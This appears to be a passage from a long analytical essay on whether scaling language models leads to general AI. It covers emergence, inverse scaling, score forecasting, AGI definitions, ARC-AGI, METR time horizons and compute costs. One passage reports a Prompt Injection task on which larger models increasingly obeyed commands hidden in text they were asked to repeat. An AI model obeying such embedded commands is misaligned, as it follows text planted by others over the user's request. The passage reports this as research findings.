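Next, they examined the claims of emergence on BIG-bench. Two scoring rules, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule, accounted for over 92% of the cases that Jason Wei had identified by hand. On four tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer. The jumps disappeared. The 92% would be more telling if they had also reported how many BIG-bench tasks use those two rules in the first place. But they made a fair point about chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics for each and 10 families of models, so a few combinations should look like jumps by luck alone. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the product is 88,000.)

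Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They took small networks that classify or reconstruct images, for which they knew of no reported emergent abilities, and changed only the scoring. A network now succeeded only if it classified several images in a row correctly, or if its error in reconstructing an image fell below a cutoff. Under this scoring, performance rose suddenly with network size instead of steadily.

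Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of the reported jumps were artefacts, but they did not claim that real jumps are impossible. They couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because outsiders had no access to those models.

A common reply is that people care about the scores that jump. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who wants to use the model, the ability arrives late and quickly, even if edit distance improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Schaeffer paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

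*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a more technical objection, that a smooth substitute metric can improve without any gain in ability. Take a test with four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, a much better score because lower is better. Neither model uses the question, so a family of models that moved gradually from the first behavior to the second would improve its score steadily without learning anything about the task. The study also found tasks on which models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring was continuous.

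Much of this dispute treats two claims as one, that the jumps are sharp and that they are unpredictable. In the ten-token example the score rises sharply, but anyone who knows how the loss on the answers falls can calculate when it will rise. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some real jumps have this form, but only afterwards, using the large model's outputs. To support the second premise, someone has to predict such a jump before seeing those outputs.

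### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A forecast can also get the direction of change in scores wrong. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, and none demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences to win a higher one.

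In one of the tasks, Memo Trap, the model has to complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Larger models have memorized the proverb better, so they are more likely to write "fonder". In another, NeQA, the model has to say what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models choose at random, and larger models do worse than that because they link "beagle" with "dog" but fail to account for the "not".

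If that is the reason, an even larger model might process the "not" correctly and score better again. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this with PaLM, which was trained with about five times the compute of the largest model in the contest. The table gives their results, and GPT-4's where McKenzie and colleagues report them. "Falls, then rises" means accuracy dropped at medium sizes and improved again at larger ones.

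| Task | What the model has to do | Trend in PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Falls, then rises | |
| Memo Trap | End a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way | Falls, then rises | Worse than guessing |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Falls, then rises | |
| Modus Tollens | Accept "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Falls, then rises | Nearly perfect |
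| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Falls, then rises | |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Rises | Nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Falls | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Falls | Good |
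| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat a sentence without obeying a command inside it | Falls | |

By this count, seven of the eleven trends had reversed or disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues are less impressed, because on at least four of the six tasks where accuracy fell and then rose, the full PaLM still did worse than the smallest version. When the prompt included one solved example, the steady decline also disappeared on all four remaining tasks.

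Some of the original declines may also have been less meaningful than they looked. The right answer in Modus Tollens is always "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100% while a larger model that always answers "no" scores zero, and neither score is much evidence of how well the model handles logic.

Scores can also rise with scale and then fall. On Prompt Injection, models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP as they learned to copy sentences, then got worse as they became better at obeying the commands hidden in them. So an early decline is poor evidence of a permanent limit, and an early rise may not continue. But these tasks were rare enough that McKenzie and colleagues had to offer prize money to find them.

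Newer models still have this problem. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 problems in standard benchmarks, in families that included models of up to 405 billion parameters. These problems made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The study calls the effect very large, but exaggerates it by measuring it on the problems selected for showing a decline. The title also suggests that limiting the length of answers can restore the larger models' lead. If so, many of the failures come from how the models answer and not from what they know. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a related effect, in which more *inference compute* (the arithmetic a trained model does to produce an answer) lowers accuracy on some specially designed tasks.

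### What happens when people try to forecast scores

Most forecasts predict loss from compute, and then task scores from loss. The second step works best if the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, whether they reached it through more parameters, more data or even a randomised architecture. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and ability doesn't always improve as loss falls.

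The loss predicts task scores less reliably when models are trained on different text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4's web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that in machine translation, the loss can keep falling while the translations get worse by the usual measures.

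OpenAI made the best-known forecast of a task score, for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A computer runs each program that the model writes and checks whether it passes a series of tests. According to the GPT-4 report, the researchers used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and fitted the curve

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are constants. The logarithm undoes the compounding in the ten-token example. If a program of L tokens works only when every token is right, then −ln(pass rate) is L times the loss per token, and it should fall as smoothly as the loss does.

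The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered their forecasts before training ended. They published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. They reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. This is impressive, but the method requires the small models to solve each problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore can't forecast the abilities people most want to know about, which are those the small models lack entirely.

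According to the same report, some abilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task on which accuracy fell with size across three GPT-3 models and fell again with GPT-3.5. The trend suggested that GPT-4 would fail, but it answered every question correctly.

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI measured how much averaging scores across tasks makes them easier to predict. He used models of eleven architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and extrapolated from weaker models to ones with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier models, and 18 points for single BIG-bench tasks. The single-task predictions were still better than chance, but an error of 18 points can be the difference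 between a useless system and a useful one. If the errors on different tasks were independent, averaging over 23 of them would reduce 18 points to about 4. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that most of the errors cancel out but some are common to many tasks.

Multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to predict from the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step from the raw probabilities to the final score weakens the relationship with compute, because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model answers a question correctly by giving the right answer a probability of 3% and each of the three wrong ones 1%, with the rest going to words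 that aren't among the options. A larger model that gives the right answer 30% and one wrong answer 35% has a far lower loss on the right answer, but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which the ordinary loss doesn't measure.

Lourie and colleagues tested how often scores on single tasks follow a simple law. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), and checked whether the score was roughly a straight-line function of a transformed loss. This held for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, the scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction or rose suddenly. The finding is compatible with the earlier study's title, because Gadre and colleagues had successfully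 forecast an average over a selection of tasks, using experiments with a twentieth of the compute.

Even the 39% depends on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another research group, whose models had up to a billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean law in the other. One difference between the studies was the number of answer options. On BoolQ, the second group's models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too similar to reveal one. These results all come from small models, so some tasks may lack a trend just because they are too hard for those models, and the share of predictable tasks could be higher at the scale of commercial systems. But small models' results are still the relevant ones for predicting commercial systems from small experiments.

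### Better methods

Newer methods predict scores better by using more information than the average loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), first predict the loss on a task's correct answers and then convert it into accuracy. They trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute of their targets, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, their forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. This is far better than Owen's 18 points, even though they forecast over a larger range of compute. But they controlled the training text and method, whereas Owen had to use models that different companies had built in different ways.

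*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens, instead of using a fixed formula. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were 44% better on average than those from the usual S-shaped curve fitted to the average loss. This suggests that averaging the losses discards useful information. However, a trained network may give unreasonable forecasts outside the range of the data, where a formula has a known shape.

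*Observational Scaling Laws* instead uses models that other people have already trained. It condenses their scores on standard benchmarks into a few underlying measures and uses these to predict scores on harder tasks. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an *agent*, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions. It also predicted several of the abilities listed as emergent. These tests were retrospective. The method also predicts scores from other scores, so a forecaster still needs to know how the next model will do on the standard benchmarks.

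Some recent work predicts accuracy directly from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that such a law can work with only two fitted constants, provided that the models already do better than chance. That condition again excludes abilities that haven't appeared yet. The forecasts also tend to cover a modest range of compute. In the second paper's test, the forecast extends from the first 80,000 steps of training to step 1.4 million, about an 18-fold increase in compute.

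Forecasts based on loss or pretraining compute are also harder to apply to commercial models, because these are trained further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling* points out that this further training, for example on following instructions, can change task scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. Customers may therefore learn little about the product from a correct forecast for the pretrained model.

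The evidence supports the second premise for average scores across many tasks, when the training method stays the same and compute increases perhaps ten- to a hundredfold. Scores on some single tasks are also predictable, mainly those on which small models already succeed occasionally. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly described overall performance as partly predictable, but expressed doubt that anyone could reliably predict far in advance when specific abilities would appear. Prediction methods have improved since then, but mostly for abilities already visible in small models.

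That is enough for the weak conclusion, as long as the scores measure something real. The strong conclusion depends on whether particular abilities appear, and a rising average is poor evidence for that. If general AI required fifty abilities, and a larger model scored 100% on forty-nine of them and zero on the last, its average would be 98%.

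## Whether higher benchmark scores show more general ability

The third premise is that when a larger model's benchmark scores rise about as much as its developers predicted, the gain reflects more general ability and not just skill at the tests. This is hard to judge, partly because researchers disagree about what general ability is, so the same improvement can be major progress under one definition and almost none under another.

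### What counts as general

The most familiar definitions of general AI compare a system with people, one task at a time. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, turned this into a scale for Google DeepMind. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. They placed ChatGPT and its competitors of September 2023 on the lowest level, "Emerging", for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Those models were competent at short essays and simple code, but not at most tasks.

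Two people could agree about every benchmark score and still disagree about whether general AI exists, because they define it differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general AI because they could do so many kinds of things. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the first definition is at "Emerging" and the second is three levels higher, at "Exceptional".

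A higher benchmark score is progress on this scale if the benchmark resembles the tasks that count, but Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks those are or what share of them a system must pass, and they propose no benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, although systems can master a wider or narrower range of tasks. There is also a conflict of interest, because the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026).

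François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition that is much less favourable to the argument from scaling. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills. He objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program's skill is no such evidence, because its programmers may have supplied it. In simplified form, each task contributes

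skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and the total is an average over tasks, weighted by how much people value them. Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information that it received in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't already give away. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, each with priors of 0.2. If one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the first counts as twice as intelligent, because 0.4 is half of 0.8. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program, but they indicate what a good test should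 control for.

Chollet defines intelligence by how much skill a system gains relative to its experience, so a higher score that comes from more training text may not be progress, because the experience grows along with the skill. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt is closer to this definition, provided the task was new to the model.

A third approach borrows from human intelligence tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper uses a standard theory of human cognition to divide ability into ten domains, worth 10 points each.

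| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Models raise their total on this test by improving in the areas where they are weak. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Getting better at mathematics would add nothing, since GPT-5 already has full marks in it. The ten separate scores are therefore more informative than the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that with a simple average, a very high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability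 in another. If the total were a geometric mean instead (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), GPT-5 would get zero, because it scores zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total can mislead, and say that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

This method also relies on benchmarks. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a model has to score above 85% on PIQA and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment. MT-NLG scored 83% on PIQA in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such scores as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability, since a fixed set of questions never covers all of it.

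Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues list ten mental faculties and propose testing systems on private questions, under the same conditions as a large sample of people. Their sample would represent all adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill. The difference matters a great deal for specialised skills, because a system that knows hardly any Hungarian could still translate it better than the median adult. Burnell and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks cannot measure these faculties reliably, and they see large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social understanding and *metacognition*, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

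### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for the third premise is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people long ago and summarise it with a *general factor*, called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this research.

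*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* tests this directly by applying principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted sums that best reproduce a large table of numbers, to many models' scores on standard benchmarks. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, which amounts to a measure of general capability. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, these sums rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

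So many benchmark scores would be unlikely to move together if each reflected only practice at one test, but their common factor doesn't have to be a general ability. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so data pooled from children of all ages would show a strong common factor behind them. Similarly, training with more compute usually means training on more text about every subject, so a model's scores in law and biology can rise together even if it learned the two separately. The analysis also can't detect an ability that none of the benchmarks test. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, but a table of exam scores would show only the mathematics.

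Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts the common factor on a single scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them all to

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. No single benchmark is useful for long, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. But some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, and Epoch AI uses these overlaps to compare models that don't share a benchmark.

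Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give the following values for models that were at or near the frontier at release.

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

All four are OpenAI models. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the index rose by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024. So average performance on hard benchmarks has shown no sign of levelling off. The units are arbitrary, though, so a score of 167 doesn't mean that a model is a third more capable than one that scores 125.8. The index also assumes that each model has a single capability, so it can't show that such a capability exists. Two models with the same ECI could have quite different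 strengths.

### How a score can rise for other reasons

Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, is the simplest way for a score to mislead. MT-NLG's developers searched their training text for overlaps with the benchmarks, but removing copied passages doesn't remove close imitations. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the tests. They recommend rephrasing the questions and checking whether the score drops. Shortcuts are a separate problem, because a model can use them without having seen the test. In the HANS experiment, for example, MT-NLG relied on shared words.

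Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which became one of the main measures of progress in programming, has 500 problems taken from real software projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and automated checks decide whether it succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Because bad checks lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, the final score could be wrong in either direction. If the bad checks always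 rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model could beat that only by guessing or remembering what the checks required.

The choice of tasks may distort estimates of general ability more than any of these faults. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark, because that makes testing cheap and repeatable. A computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but nobody has a reliable automatic way to mark a negotiation or a year of managing a team. Morris and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that people value, even if this means giving up measures that are easy to automate. Automatic marking also makes a task suitable for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Developers can therefore train models most heavily on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure best, so scores could rise considerably faster than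 ability at everything else.

Chollet suggests that benchmark designers measure how well success on a test predicts success on a range of real tasks, as psychologists do when they validate tests for people. Few designers have adopted this remedy.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed his own benchmark so that developers couldn't easily get a high score by adding training data or built-in knowledge. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on ideas that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects and counting, so knowing many facts doesn't help.

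For several years, larger models made almost no progress on the ARC benchmark. ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark, reported in 2024 that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. Models had improved greatly on exams over the same period, so the puzzles required something that the general factor in exam scores did not capture. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more inference compute. OpenAI had trained the tested version on some of the public practice puzzles. By 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle.

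Chollet's definition requires efficient learning as well as accuracy, and a system that tries thousands of possible answers isn't learning efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and includes efficiency in its score. It replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments, similar to video games, that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures *action efficiency*, the number of moves a player needs to solve an environment on first seeing it. A system beats the benchmark if it is at least as efficient as people, averaged over environments that the system's developers have never seen. People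 can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize has published these results for AI systems.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first row shows the best launch result from a revised version of the paper. The original version put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. That model comes from the same release that had almost solved ARC-AGI-1, so very little of its skill at grid puzzles carried over to a new format. The two scores aren't on the same scale, since ARC-AGI-3 also penalises wasted moves, but such a large gap is hard to explain by scoring alone. The gap supports Chollet's view that skill at a test can be narrow, even when the test was designed to prevent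 that.

The rest of the table shows that the best score on the Standard harness rose from half a percent to 62.7% within six months, which weakens the launch results as evidence of a lasting limit. A *harness* is the software that gives a model information from the test and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for every company's models and regards those results as the fair comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information remains available to the model during a game. The 99.9% score with that harness dates from the same day as the 62.7% score, so the difference did not come from an improvement in the model.

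Which number is right depends on what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use. They admit that this makes a model seem more intelligent in a better harness, like a person handed a calculator. The 99.9% figure may better predict what customers can do with GPT-6 Astra, but the argument about scaling concerns the model itself, so 62.7% is more relevant there.

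OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming the model is general AI. That caution is justified. The environments are private, so the model can't have memorised them, but developers could have built thousands of similar games to train it on. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience, and we can't tell from the score how much of it the model had.

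A modest version of the third premise still holds. Higher scores on many varied benchmarks go with broader ability, but mainly on the kinds of task that the benchmarks include. The ARC results suggest that a new kind of task can still expose a large gap in ability, and that developers can then close it quickly. If people have to find each gap before it can be closed, a system may improve for a long time without being general in Chollet's sense.

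### How long a task can a model finish?

Most benchmarks consist of short questions, but most jobs involve long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, therefore measures progress by the length of tasks. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones a model can complete. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can reliably do every one-hour task.

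| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR later corrected the figures for recent models downward by up to 20%. Anthropic reports the last two in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Early on, METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon reported as "at least 16 hours" could therefore be 17 hours or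 100, and METR can't measure the trend much further with these tasks.

The horizon is easier to relate to real work than an exam score, but it measures how long a task a model can complete, not how many kinds of task it can do. A model could finish a week of programming without help and still be unable to do most other jobs.

Why have horizons grown so fast if the loss falls so slowly? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an explanation based on the same arithmetic as the ten-token answer. A run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t, where p is the accuracy per step, so the number of steps a model can finish with a success rate of s is

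H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer. Someone who looks only at short tests would see a gain of less than one percentage point, and could conclude that progress has stalled just as models are becoming useful for long projects. But that gain requires the model to make a tenth as many errors, and the formula doesn't show that this takes little compute. Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, each halving would take roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, by Pearce and Song's exponents. No developer has increased its compute that much every seven months,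 so the loss curve alone can't explain METR's trend.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the model never recovers from one. Recovery can make a large difference. A programmer who makes a mistake usually finds out when the program fails, and fixes it. If a model with 99% accuracy per step caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, it could complete tasks about as long as those a model with 99.9% accuracy could complete without recovering from any.

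Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's accuracy had fallen below 50% by the fifteenth. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the benefit of size.

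The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers increased. Apparently a model tends to continue a pattern of mistakes in its own record, as one might expect from a system trained to predict what comes next. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. In these tests, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed accurate over a long record if it was correct, but greater scale did not stop a record full of errors from making them less accurate.

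Reasoning before answering did solve this problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever their earlier answers were. This may be because the training rewards correct answers rather than continuing the text, or because the models no longer saw their earlier reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, could add up no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, Claude 4 Sonnet's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.95% per step and GPT-5's to about 99.99%, a difference that would hardly show up on an ordinary benchmark.

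Adding up a list is very different from a real project, and an ordinary computer program does it without errors. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where the plan may be wrong and each action can change what has to happen next. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, including one in which the agent shops on a simulated website.

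## Whether money, data and power allow scaling to continue

The fourth premise, that scale can keep growing, was already open to doubt in October 2021. Some forum readers discussing MT-NLG thought growth in model size was slowing. One added that computing used to get ten times cheaper every four years but now took 10 to 16 years to do so. Another replied that this slowdown had begun years earlier and that large companies had kept spending anyway.

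The first group was right about dense models, since Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was still smaller than MT-NLG. But training compute kept growing because developers trained models on much more text.

### The CSET forecast

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) tried to work out how long anyone could afford the growth in compute. OpenAI had found that the compute used to train record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Lohn and Musser extended this trend and priced the compute at about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, the cost of renting Google's AI chips if they ran at full speed.

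| What one training run would cost as much as | Cost | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

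Cheaper computing would hardly have helped. The last date would be only five months later if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and eleven months later if it doubled every two years. Chips were also a limit, since by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also thought that coordinating so many processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

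They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already. They were right, and MT-NLG was better evidence than they realised. They thought its developers had published too little to work out how much compute it used, but a forum reader had already done so. Continuing the old trend would have required roughly 500,000 petaFLOP/s-days by October 2021, and MT-NLG used about 9,900.

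But Lohn and Musser also expected developers to rely much less on compute, which did not happen. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The old trend would have reached a million petaFLOP/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the end of 2021. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI dates to February 2025. That delay of about three years is long for an investor but makes little difference to whether scaling eventually reaches general AI.

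### How much scale has grown

Training costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these figures are consistent with the growth in compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, although they cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for almost four-fifths of that growth and cheaper chips for the rest. At 49% a year, computing gets ten times cheaper in about six years, much faster than the forum reader's 10 to 16. The gains were uneven, however. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over the market.

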